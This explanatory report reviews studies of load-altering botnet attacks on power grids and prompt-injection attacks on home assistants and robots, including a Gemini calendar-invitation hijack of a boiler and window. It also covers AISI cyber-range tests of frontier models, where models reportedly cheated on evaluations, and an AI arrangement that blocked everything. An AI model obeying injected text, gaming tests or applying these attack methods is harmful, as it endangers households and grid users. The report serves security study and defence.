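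A year later, Huang and colleagues replied with a simulation that included much more of the grid's protective equipment. The most important addition was automatic load shedding. When the frequency falls to a preset level, switches cut off blocks of customers that the operator chose in advance, sparing critical sites such as hospitals. With the Texas settings they used, the grid sheds 5% of its load at 59.3 Hz, a total of 15% at 58.9 Hz and a total of 25% at 58.3 Hz. This brings demand closer to supply before the generators disconnect to avoid damage.

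They first tested this on a version of the small 315 MW model. In a simulation without load shedding, a 15% rise in demand caused every generator to disconnect. With load shedding, the grid cut off 15% of its demand and stabilized, and all the generators and lines stayed in service.

They also changed how overloaded lines behave. The cascade model in *BlackIoT* removes a line as soon as it carries more than its rated power. A real line heats up and sags, and its protective switch trips after a delay that depends on the size of the overload. During an emergency, operators may deliberately overload lines to gain capacity.

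Huang and colleagues then simulated attacks on a real North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes, which they agreed not to name. A 1% rise in demand, equal to switching on about 823,000 air conditioners, lowered the frequency from 60 Hz to about 59.9 Hz and triggered no protection. A 10% rise, which would take more than eight million air conditioners, made the grid cut off 5% of its load, and the frequency stopped falling.

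At 30%, or about 24 million air conditioners, the damage was greater. After a sudden rise in demand, parts of the grid shed a quarter of their load and began to run at different frequencies from the rest, which would leave the grid more vulnerable to a second problem. The formula above can't capture these differences in frequency because it treats all the generators as one machine. After a sudden 30% fall in demand, generators supplying a quarter of the grid's output disconnected, which brought the frequency back close to normal. Neither attack blacked out the whole grid.

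They also simulated an attacker who raises demand by 10% and then, once the frequency begins to recover, lowers it by about twice as much. The frequency overshot and settled at 61.7 Hz, just below the 61.8 Hz at which generators disconnect immediately. Under the same settings, generators also disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 Hz, so they would still disconnect if the frequency stayed at 61.7 Hz. Some disconnections might help, as they did after the 30% fall in demand, but the simulation was too short to show what would happen.

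An attacker could also repeat the attack until the grid had no load left to shed. Huang and colleagues calculate that this would take at least five rounds, and each round would probably disconnect some of the appliances the attacker controls.

These results make a total blackout look much less likely, but the attack could still do harm. Huang and colleagues count load shedding as a success because it saves the rest of the grid. But the 5% of load that the grid sheds in the 10% attack is still about 4,000 MW, which could leave several million people without power, even if only for a few hours.

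### Attacking where the grid is weakest

Both studies mostly spread the extra demand across the whole grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) showed that this choice matters a great deal by simulating an attacker who chooses where and when to increase demand. Cardenas had also co-written the earlier, reassuring reply.

This simulation used a standard model of the New England grid, with 39 nodes and about 6,100 MW of demand, and included more kinds of protective equipment than Huang and colleagues had. When the attacker switched on devices across the whole grid at once, the protections nearly always worked. Attacks from three neighbouring nodes succeeded considerably more often, but only if the attacker picked the right nodes. Only five or six of the 9,139 possible sets of three gave reasonable success rates.

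These attacks exploit voltage. A large change in frequency requires a large change in total demand, because frequency is nearly the same across a grid, but voltage varies from place to place. If demand jumps in an area where voltage support is already weak, distant generators can't deliver enough power over the long lines to help, and the voltage there can collapse. Ordinary load shedding cuts customers off evenly across the grid, so it does little for the area in trouble. In one simulated case, the whole grid went down about ten seconds after the attack began.

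Shekari and colleagues simulated an attacker who controlled 150,000 devices of 3 kW each, spread evenly over the grid, and who used published operating data to estimate which nodes were closest to collapse. They report a success rate of up to 91%. This figure needs careful reading because they compare the methods by F-1 score, which combines how often a recommended attack worked with how many of the workable moments the method found. An attacker who struck at a random moment would do much worse. The simulated attacker waited at most about three hours for a workable opportunity.

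An attacker using only the devices at three of the 39 nodes would control about 11,500 devices and 35 MW, roughly 0.6% of the grid's demand. For such a small change to bring down the whole grid, those nodes must already have been very close to collapse. Shekari and colleagues argue that modern grids often run near their limits because spare capacity is expensive.

### Why the simulations disagree

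Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about the condition of the grid before the attack. Huang and colleagues were surprised that a 1% rise in demand could black out most of Poland, since any grid that meets the N-1 criterion should survive the loss of a large power station. They suspect that the 2008 model did not meet it. Soltan and colleagues had argued in advance that an attack differs from the loss of a generator because it changes demand in many places, so it can overload lines that would be fine if one generator failed. Huang and colleagues accept that the flows would differ but doubt that a 1% change would matter. They tested a different grid, so their result doesn't directly show what would have happened in Poland.

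The same question applies to the New England model. If a few thousand homes at each of three nodes can make it collapse, it may also be unable to survive an ordinary equipment failure at that moment. In that case, the simulation would mainly show that a badly run grid is fragile.

The results also depend on what the attacker knows. Shekari and colleagues assume the attacker knows the layout of the grid and gets fresh data every few minutes. When they added an average error of 5% to the generation and consumption data, their better method performed about 26% worse. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan and colleagues think an attacker can keep trying, but Shekari and colleagues expect repeated failures to expose the botnet, as customers report faulty appliances and the utility notices odd changes in demand.

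The defence in *MaDIoT 2.0* is a fairly simple change to load shedding. Instead of cutting customers off evenly, the grid starts where the voltage is falling fastest, which is probably near the attack. This greatly reduced the attacker's success in the New England model and still worked in simulations of natural faults, although Shekari and colleagues want more testing of such faults. Operators can also adjust generators in advance. In *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (2019), Soltan, Mittal and Poor developed two methods of choosing generator output so that a sudden change in demand would not immediately overload any line. On the New England model, protection against changes of up to 8% raised operating costs by at most 6% with one method and 2% with the other.

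On balance, the evidence suggests that evenly spread attacks are a poor way to black out a well-protected grid, and that concentrated attacks are a more serious concern. None of these studies tested a concentrated attack on a detailed model of a large real grid. Huang and colleagues left the idea for future work.

### Moving prices without a blackout

An attacker could also use the appliances to make money. Grid operators schedule most generation a day ahead, based on demand forecasts. If demand exceeds the forecast, they have to buy extra electricity from reserve generators, which usually costs more. In the *BlackIoT* simulation, a slow 5% rise in demand at peak hours increased operating costs by about 20% in the worst case. In the best case, where reserve generators cost about the same as the others, operating costs rose by only about 5%. A company that owned reserve generators would profit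 from the higher price.

Shekari and Beyah of Georgia Tech, with two co-authors, studied this kind of fraud in *MaMIoT* (2021). According to a later paper by Shekari and colleagues, a fraudster who controls the botnet knows how demand will change before other traders do, and can use this to predict the market and bet on the price before it moves.

Unlike an attack meant to cause a blackout, this one does not have to defeat the grid's protections, and a small change in demand may look like an ordinary effect of weather or people's habits. It also gives criminals a profit motive that wrecking equipment lacks. But the fraudster has to trade in the electricity market to collect the profit, which leaves records that investigators can check. The attack would raise bills, possibly for a long time, without damaging equipment. It would be more covert than any of the blackout attacks, but it would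 hardly count as sabotage.

### Heat pumps, car chargers and batteries

The early studies concentrated on air conditioners and water heaters. More recent work also covers equipment that companies already switch remotely to help balance the grid. Myrén and colleagues studied such equipment in Sweden, where heat pumps, car chargers and large batteries can adjust their power use when the grid needs it. Firms called aggregators control many of these devices together, so an attacker who broke into an aggregator could in principle command hundreds or thousands of devices without breaking into each one.

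Myrén and colleagues used a simple nine-node model and checked it against three real disturbances in Sweden. It reproduced the depth of the frequency drops fairly well. In the largest case, the frequency fell to 49.17 Hz in the model and 49.3 Hz in the real grid. The timing was much less accurate: the model recovered in about 12 seconds, while the real grid takes around 30.

They found a roughly straight-line relation between the size of an attack and the lowest frequency:

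lowest frequency = 49.92 − 0.06 × X

Here X is the extra demand as a percentage of average generation. Sweden starts cutting customers off automatically when the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, which by this formula happens when X is about 19. Average generation is about 17,800 MW, so the attacker would need about 3,300 MW of extra demand. That is nearly twice the 1,747 MW of adjustable equipment that Sweden's grid operator expected the country to have in 2025.

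Myrén and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attacks are already feasible, because an attacker would need less than 1,747 MW to push the frequency below 49.5 Hz. But a drop below 49.5 Hz is much less severe than a blackout. Accidents have caused such drops in Sweden's real grid at least three times since 2011, and the grid recovered each time.

The margin may shrink by 2030, when adjustable equipment is expected to total 8,000 MW and demand 25,800 MW. An attacker would then need to control about 60% of that equipment to lower the frequency to 48.8 Hz, if the same formula held. But more than half of the 8,000 MW would belong to hydrogen plants. Heat pumps and car chargers together would provide 1,800 MW, or about 7% of demand, which would be enough to lower the frequency to roughly 49.5 Hz.

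An attacker can disturb the grid's frequency more with the same devices by alternately raising and lowering demand than by only raising it. In one simulation by Myrén and colleagues, alternately raising and lowering demand by 8% moved the frequency more than twice as far from normal as only raising demand and then returning it to its starting level. Repeating the attack did not make the swings grow indefinitely, though it could strain equipment. An attacker could also use solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, because turning many off at once removes supply and so lowers the frequency much as extra demand does.

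Other recent studies make the simulated grids or attackers more realistic. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025) uses a 36-zone model of Britain's grid and includes batteries that respond quickly to changes in frequency, so batteries can be both a target and a defence. In *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (2025), Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues simulate the communication network along with the grid, because some protections depend on messages arriving. Their attacker adjusts demand in response to live frequency measurements. *From Balance to Breach* (2025) illustrates why such feedback might help an attacker. After a disturbance had pushed the frequency out of its normal range, an attacker using only 15% of a battery's maximum power made the frequency swing rapidly back and forth. That percentage applies to one battery in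 a simulated system and can't simply be scaled up to a country.

### What AI would add

Soltan, Huang, Shekari, Myrén and their colleagues simulated attackers that use no AI. Most send a single command to switch devices on or off. The attacker in *MaDIoT 2.0* also has to find the weakest nodes, but does so with standard engineering calculations that take less than five seconds each time. Shekari and colleagues mention that image-recognition software could speed up mapping a grid, but an attacker has to do that only once and could do it by hand.

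An AI system might learn a better attack strategy by practising on a simulated grid, much as such systems learn to play games. But as with a human attacker's strategy, one that works in the simulation may fail on the real grid if the simulation is slightly wrong. The system couldn't practise much on the real grid without revealing the botnet. The gain from better targeting may also be limited, given how much the simulated attacks in *MaDIoT 2.0* achieved without AI.

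AI seems more likely to help attackers at an earlier stage, when they look for flaws in appliances or in the cloud services that control them. None of the four studies models that stage.

### Whether anyone could assemble the botnet

The largest gap in this evidence is that the simulations assume the attacker already controls the appliances. Gaining that control is probably harder than the comparison with Mirai suggests. Mirai's operators could use cameras and routers anywhere in the world, since any of them could send internet traffic. A load-altering attack needs devices that draw a kilowatt or more and are all on the same grid. Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that taking over enough of these devices may be much harder.

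The share of homes an attacker needs varies widely between studies. In the 2008 Polish model it is 1.5% of households, with one air conditioner each. In the New England model the attacker controls a device in about 7% of homes but uses only some of them in a single strike. A real attacker would need extra devices to allow for those that can't respond. An air conditioner already running at full power can't add to demand, and a water heater with a full tank of hot water won't draw power unless someone also raises its temperature setting.

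Route Fifty (2019) reported that an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory judged such attacks unlikely but said they could become more likely. The number of suitable devices has since grown. *BlackIoT* used an estimate of 17.5 million North American homes with smart thermostats in 2018, and by 2022 Shekari and colleagues put the number of smart heating and cooling systems in the region at more than 30 million.

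These totals give little indication of how many devices one attacker could control. Thirty million systems from hundreds of makers, each with different software, would be very hard to take over together. But if one manufacturer's cloud service or one aggregator controlled a million of them on a single grid, an attacker might need only one successful break-in. Researchers would probably learn more about the danger by measuring how much power each of these companies can switch remotely on each grid than by running another simulation of what happens after a takeover.

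## Experiments on home assistants and smart-home products

Researchers can test the hijacking of a home assistant on real products, which they can't do with a blackout. In experiments on Google's Gemini assistant, Nassi and colleagues used calendar invitations to operate lights, a window and a boiler.

### From a calendar invitation to a boiler

Several AI agents work together inside the Gemini assistant. A central language model, the orchestrator, exchanges messages with the user, plans what to do and passes tasks to specialised agents. One agent reads the calendar, another reads email, and another operates the home devices linked to the user's account. Google designed the system so that only the orchestrator can start an agent, which means the calendar agent can't switch on a boiler by itself. But the orchestrator receives whatever the calendar agent returns, including the titles of the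 user's events.

The attack begins with a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions for Gemini. When the user later asks Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar agent passes the title to the orchestrator, which treats the instructions as if they came from the user. In the home experiments, the instructions delayed the action until the user gave an ordinary reply, such as thanking Gemini. The orchestrator then started the home agent, which turned on the boiler or opened the window. Because the orchestrator itself started the home agent, the attack bypassed the rule that agents may not start one another.

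The attacker needs the victim's email address but no password. The victim must have linked devices to Gemini and must ask it about events instead of looking at the calendar. The calendar must also accept the invitation. Google lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to leave the default setting alone, and add that a spouse, a boss or a former friend may already count as a known sender.

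The researchers ran all the experiments on their own accounts and filmed them, but they do not report a success rate over repeated attempts. The study therefore shows that the attack could work, but not how reliably.

### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

The home experiments are part of a set of 14 scenarios, which Nassi and colleagues divide into five classes. Short-term context poisoning misleads Gemini during one conversation, while long-term memory poisoning plants content in the information Gemini saves between conversations. In tool misuse, the agent that read the hidden text also does the damage, as when the calendar agent deletes an event. Automatic agent invocation triggers a different agent, such as the one that controls the home. Automatic app invocation opens another app on an Android phone.

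| Class | Scenario | Risk when tested | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Offensive or abusive speech | High | Low |
| | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening a window | Critical | Medium |
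| | Turning on a boiler | High | Low |
| | Switching lights | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| | Finding the user's location | High | Low |
| | Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| | Stealing details of meetings | Very high | Medium |
| | Stealing emails | Critical | Medium |
| | A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |

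The researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks themselves, and three of those changed something in the home's physical surroundings. They inferred the phishing scenario from their spam experiment and the worm from their theft of email subjects. Another researcher had already demonstrated the disinformation attack.

### How an easily reversed nuisance became a high risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their risk method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They score six factors from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack, and take the average as the likelihood. For the boiler the scores are:

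- equipment: 3, because a laptop is enough
- expertise: 2, for someone with the skills of a computing graduate
- window of opportunity: 3, because the attack can happen at any time
- knowledge: 2, because the attacker needs the user's email address
- preparation time: 3, for less than a day
- user interaction: 2, because the user only has to make a common request

The average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5. An average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely".

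They then rate four kinds of impact and use the highest rating as the overall impact. For the boiler, they rate the operational and financial impacts as minor, the privacy impact as negligible, and the safety impact as moderate, so the overall impact is moderate. In their matrix, a very likely attack with a moderate impact is a High risk. If they had counted only the operational impact, the risk would have been Medium.

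Under this rule, the window is rated a Critical risk. Its operational impact is also minor, but its privacy impact is critical because someone might photograph the resident.

Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73% of the threats pose a High to Critical risk because they rate every scenario except phishing "very likely", which makes nearly any scenario with at least one moderate impact a High risk. Their list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71%. The figure would be 73% if the video attack, which they carried out by invitation and by email, were counted twice. The 73% figure is a poor measure of physical danger, since only three of the ten threats involve home appliances and six are mainly about privacy.

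Some of the result also follows from how the scale is defined. Even a "negligibly affected" physical environment counts as a moderate safety impact, and an activated boiler is one of the examples given. None of the six factors covers motive, so "very likely" means only that an attack is easy, even if a stranger would gain almost nothing from turning on someone else's boiler.

### Google's fixes and the lower scores

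Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. In its full statement, reproduced on Nassi, Cohen and Yair's project page, Google described three main changes. Users must now confirm sensitive operations in Gemini, including some that control devices. Google also improved its filtering of suspicious links and deployed a classifier designed to detect malicious instructions before Gemini acts on them.

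Google says it reran the original attacks, along with many variations, and confirmed that the defences worked. The testing was internal, and in its statement Google does not say how many attacks got through or how many harmless requests the defences blocked. Google also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a working product.

Confirmation is probably the most useful of these changes for appliances, because a user who only asked about meetings has good reason to refuse a request to open the window. It works less well if people get used to approving requests without reading them. It also takes time, a drawback that *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 78 papers on attacks and defences, associates with defences that involve people.

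The lower risk ratings in the table are not measurements of Google's fixes. Nassi and colleagues considered their own package of five defences. It would keep the agents' information separate, check inputs and outputs for suspicious content, and compare what the assistant does with and without the outside text. It would also require confirmation for actions that follow from outside material and limit how many agents or tools could run in one go. They assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. With those assumptions the likelihood of the boiler attack becomes:

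(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

This makes the attack "unlikely" and lowers the risk to Low. But the limit for "unlikely" is 1.2, so one extra point on any factor would make the attack "moderately likely" and the risk Medium. They also give all five classes of attack the same score, which seems hard to justify when only one of the defences addresses tool misuse and all five address the appliance attacks.

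Outsiders could better check the fixes by attacking the updated assistant with new wording and reporting how often the attacks failed. Gemini for Home and Amazon's Alexa+ would need separate tests, because a successful defence in one assistant is no evidence about another.

### Instructions hidden in sound

Filtering text may not help if the instructions reach the assistant as sound. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that process sound directly. They repeatedly adjusted a short recording of speech, music or other sound until a model responded as the attacker wanted. They made the changes resemble the natural echo of a room so that a listener would be unlikely to notice them.

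An attacker cannot know what the user will ask, so the researchers prepared each recording with 100 sample requests and tested it with 100 different ones. Success rates across 13 models averaged 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to hijack, with success rates of 15% to 42% for attacks that did not involve tools. The researchers also made commercial voice agents from Mistral and Microsoft take unauthorised actions, such as downloading a file or emailing private information.

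These results suggest a risk to homes more than they demonstrate one. The method requires access to the model's internal workings. Some companies publish these, and the attack on the commercial agents suggests that a closely related public model can be enough, but an attacker may have nothing comparable for a closed assistant. The tools in the main tests searched the web, downloaded files, read calendars and sent email, but none operated an appliance. Most of the scenarios that Chen and colleagues describe also involve recordings and meeting audio sent directly to the model, which is easier for an attacker than playing a sound across a noisy living room.

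In one of their tests, hidden instructions told the assistant to read the user's calendar and email the contents. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on one model and 83% on another, but only 59% on a third, Voxtral-Mini, largely because it often asked the user before sending the email. Asking evidently helps, but the model controlled when to ask, and a hijacked model may not ask at all. A rule in the surrounding software that always requires confirmation would be harder for hidden instructions to bypass.

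### Printed notes and household robots

A robot that uses a camera can pick up instructions from a piece of paper. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested this with a sorting task in which fruit goes in a blue basket and vegetables in a green one. They placed printed notes on the table that contradicted the user's command, changed the sorting rule or claimed to come from someone in authority. They showed photographs of the table to three AI models and asked what the robot should do.

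The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The evidence is less varied than the total of 5,670 trials suggests, because the study used 63 different photographs. The researchers gave each model the same photograph and command ten times, with settings that make its answers nearly repeatable. No robot moved, so the trials tested the models' plans and did not measure accidents.

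Attacks on Gemini succeeded 21.3% of the time when the user simply asked for a fruit in the blue basket and 41.2% when the user spelled out the whole sorting rule, so more detailed commands did not protect the robot. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so a second check could in principle catch many of them.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model. A two-stage check was 85% to 100% effective, and masking all text in the image before the model saw it was 100% effective. However, masking also hides text the robot may need to read, such as the label on a bottle of bleach.

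Two other studies used simulated homes. In *Not What You Asked For* (2026), misleading stickers led a household robot to pick up the wrong object in 40 of 59 episodes. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) told robots in a kitchen to break a mug and an egg, or to put a knife in a microwave and close the door. They gave the model the attack text either with the user's task or among the robot's observations, as if it were written on a sign in the camera's view.

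The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, with only five runs per condition. Of the 80 runs with a single robot, 44 were classified as full hijacks, in which the attack succeeded and the real task failed. The robot resisted the attack and finished its task in only six. "Full hijack" evidently includes partial success, because in the attacks on the mug and egg the robot completed less than half of the attacker's steps on average. The robot also failed its main test task 30% of the time without an attack, so the attacks did not cause every failure.

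Instructions that reached the robot through its observations, such as a note on the wall, worked poorly for longer attacks, at least with this small model. On average, the robot completed about 63% of the two-step attack when instructed this way, but only about 15% of the four-step attack with the knife.

In ten of the 80 runs, the robot carried out both its proper task and the attacker's. An owner who checked only that the shopping was in the fridge would not notice what had happened to her mug. Hijacking could also spread between robots when one model controlled both and read their observations together. Text meant for the first robot made the second misbehave in all five runs, but text meant for the second never affected the first. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this difference to the order in which the model reads the observations and writes its commands. Sending the model a separate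 request for each robot reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Telling a command from the television

A home is full of speech and writing that nobody means as a command, so a defence has to do more than recognise attackers. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded staged scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television, and scored 17 that required a decision. In 14 of them the assistant should not act on its own, for example when a voice on television gives an order or someone holds a yoga pose that looks like a fall. It should act in the other three, including one real fall.

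The study compared simple detectors, which react to a wake word, a body position or words on a screen, with nine arrangements of AI models.

| Method | Acted wrongly (of 14) | Acted correctly (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 |
| AI model with video and a speech transcript | 4 | 0 |
| Three AI models or runs compared by a judge or vote, best result for genuine commands | 1 | 1 |
| The other seven AI arrangements | 0 or 1 | 0 |

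The arrangement that carried out one genuine command used a language model to choose between the decisions of two others. None of the nine arrangements raised the alarm for the real fall. One asked the user for confirmation in all 17 scenes, but an unconscious person could not answer.

A program that never does anything would be right in 14 of the 17 scenes, or 82%. The most accurate AI arrangement got the same score by blocking everything. An assistant can therefore have a low rate of successful attacks because it blocks too much to be useful, which is why it matters that Google's statement omits the number of harmless requests blocked.

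Only three scenes required action, which is far too few to rank products, since a single success changes the rate by 33 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also recorded what the simple detectors would be expected to do instead of running them. They suggest letting a physical sensor detect a possible fall and using an AI model to screen out false alarms. A system that always chose the better of the two methods would get 16 of the 17 scenes right, but they have not built one.

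Some text in the home deserves attention even though the user did not write it. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm that ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint on a toy, then refused a legitimate request because of words in a nearby artwork. Its proposed defence handled both cases correctly, but two staged cases are only an illustration.

The home-energy assistant in *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) checks requests against more than 50 patterns typical of attacks. But every evaluation run used a valid request, so the evaluation provides no evidence that these filters stop attacks.

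A more dependable approach is to limit what the assistant can control, because an agent without access to the front-door lock cannot open it, whatever it reads. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) gave an agent a restricted set of tools and a temporary access token for Home Assistant, a popular open-source system for running a smart home, and connected no critical devices. However, such limits can make an agent less convenient. The researchers chose not to use Home Assistant's existing, narrower interface for language models because it excluded administrative tasks they wanted the agent to do.

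### From one household to many

Nassi and colleagues argue that an attacker can expand the Gemini attack with negligible effort by sending the invitation to more people. Sending more invitations is easy, but the attack works only if the recipient asks Gemini about the calendar and has a suitable device that responds to the name in the instructions. Google can also block a known attack for all its users at once. The experiments did not test how many households the attack could still affect given these limits.

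Timing would be another problem for an attacker trying to disrupt a power grid this way, because the boiler comes on when its owner happens to talk to Gemini. If invitations turned on the 600,000 water heaters in the earlier grid example, spread evenly over a 12-hour day, demand would rise by about 4 MW a minute instead of by 3,000 MW at once, and power stations could easily keep up. An attacker might avoid this problem if the assistant could schedule actions for a set time, but the experiments did not include this.

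Nassi and colleagues also predict untargeted attacks, such as a fake restaurant listing with hidden instructions for any assistant that reads it. Other attacks might need no action from the user, because some assistants automatically summarise incoming messages. Both kinds are forecasts, but they would make it easier to reach many homes.

None of these experiments can be used to estimate how often such attacks happen, because the researchers chose the targets and staged the attacks themselves. Nassi and colleagues write that the industry has tended to rate the risk as low partly because few real attacks are known.

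The experiments also fall well short of demonstrating serious injury. Turning on a boiler does not raise its temperature setting, an open window is dangerous only if someone is there to climb through it, and the kitchen simulator did not model fire or wounds. An assistant that could also raise the boiler's setting or turn on an unattended cooker would be much more dangerous. The danger depends heavily on which devices owners connect and whether those devices accept hazardous settings, so researchers could learn more by testing such settings safely than by repeating the window experiment.

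## Tests of what AI models can do in industrial and device attacks

In the Gemini experiments, people devised the attack and the AI followed their instructions. Other tests give the model a goal and some tools, and it has to work out the attack itself.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes some of the most detailed results. It first probed models through chat, then used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden item called a flag. These challenges test one skill at a time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute built its own cyber ranges because the challenges lacked realism and defensive monitoring.

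### How a cyber range scores a model

The Last Ones, AISI's first corporate cyber range, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI records how many steps a model completes in each attempt and how often the model completes all 32.

These two scores can look very different. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed 22 steps on average and finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The three full runs account for 96 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Full completions matter more for judging the danger, since a partial intrusion may gain an attacker nothing, but the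 average shows progress before any model finishes.

With only 10 attempts, 3 of them successful, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker may not need a reliable model. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success and failures went unnoticed, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

The computing budget also affects the score. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. It might have finished some of the failed attempts with a larger budget. Cheating can also inflate scores. In July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all its cyber evaluations, so testers also have to check how a model reached the goal.

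The Last Ones has no defenders and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone gives it access, but AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Cooling Tower, the industrial range

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck on the IT sections of the range, so AISI warned against concluding that industrial equipment was still too difficult for AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed at the IT steps that come before the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. These failures are little evidence of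 how either model would have handled the industrial part.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The successful attempts had to get through the industrial steps as well as the IT ones, so they are better evidence about industrial skill than the April failures. AISI did not report in that post where the other seven attempts stopped. The improvement shows how quickly claims about what AI can't do can become outdated, even when the only change is a newer version of the same model.

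| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (corporate, 32 steps) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial, 7 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| | GPT-5.5 | None |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
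| Zero Energy (hardened corporate) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

### A better-protected office network

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional research company. It contains no industrial equipment, but many attacks on plants begin in the owner's office network. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find.

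AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, fifty runs would cost about $8,400, so computing costs alone would hardly stop a criminal group from attacking fifty companies.

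The result has important limits. A setup error let the models reach internal systems earlier than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. The test therefore measured what the models could do once inside more than how well they could break in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team to respond to alerts.

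Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks without human help. He bases this on the security practices the agency commonly sees, which are often worse than those in the range. He also said the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker usually needs a software flaw to take over a controller or an appliance, unless the device accepts commands from anyone who connects. Finding a flaw and building a working attack that uses it are separate skills.

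Tests of whether AI models can find flaws can be misleading if the testers planted the flaws. In tests by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine leading models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

That zero concerns a single flaw, and other testers have had different results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Phones are very different from pumps, but a model that can find flaws in phones might also find them in a cheap thermostat, whose maker probably spends much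 less on security.

Researchers at the security company Forescout tested exploitation on an actual PLC. They had already built an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, for one WAGO PLC, and they used Anthropic's Claude to adapt it to another WAGO model. *$536 and 8 Hours* (Paganini, 2026) adds that they had neither the PLC's source code nor a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs.

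The researchers succeeded, but they gave Claude a lot of help. They guided it through dead ends, gave it information about the PLC's machine code and corrected its false leads. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model usage fees, not counting the researchers' time. They then tried to extend the exploit so that an attacker could keep controlling the PLC remotely, but the attempt permanently disabled the device.

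The experiment shows that AI can help adapt an attack from one type of controller to another, which could make it easier to reach many sites. The attacker would still have to learn what each PLC controlled.

### Plans and practice attacks

The cybersecurity company Frenos tested whether AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. It gave ten models information about simulated systems, including water treatment and electricity distribution, and asked them for the steps to reach a set objective. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

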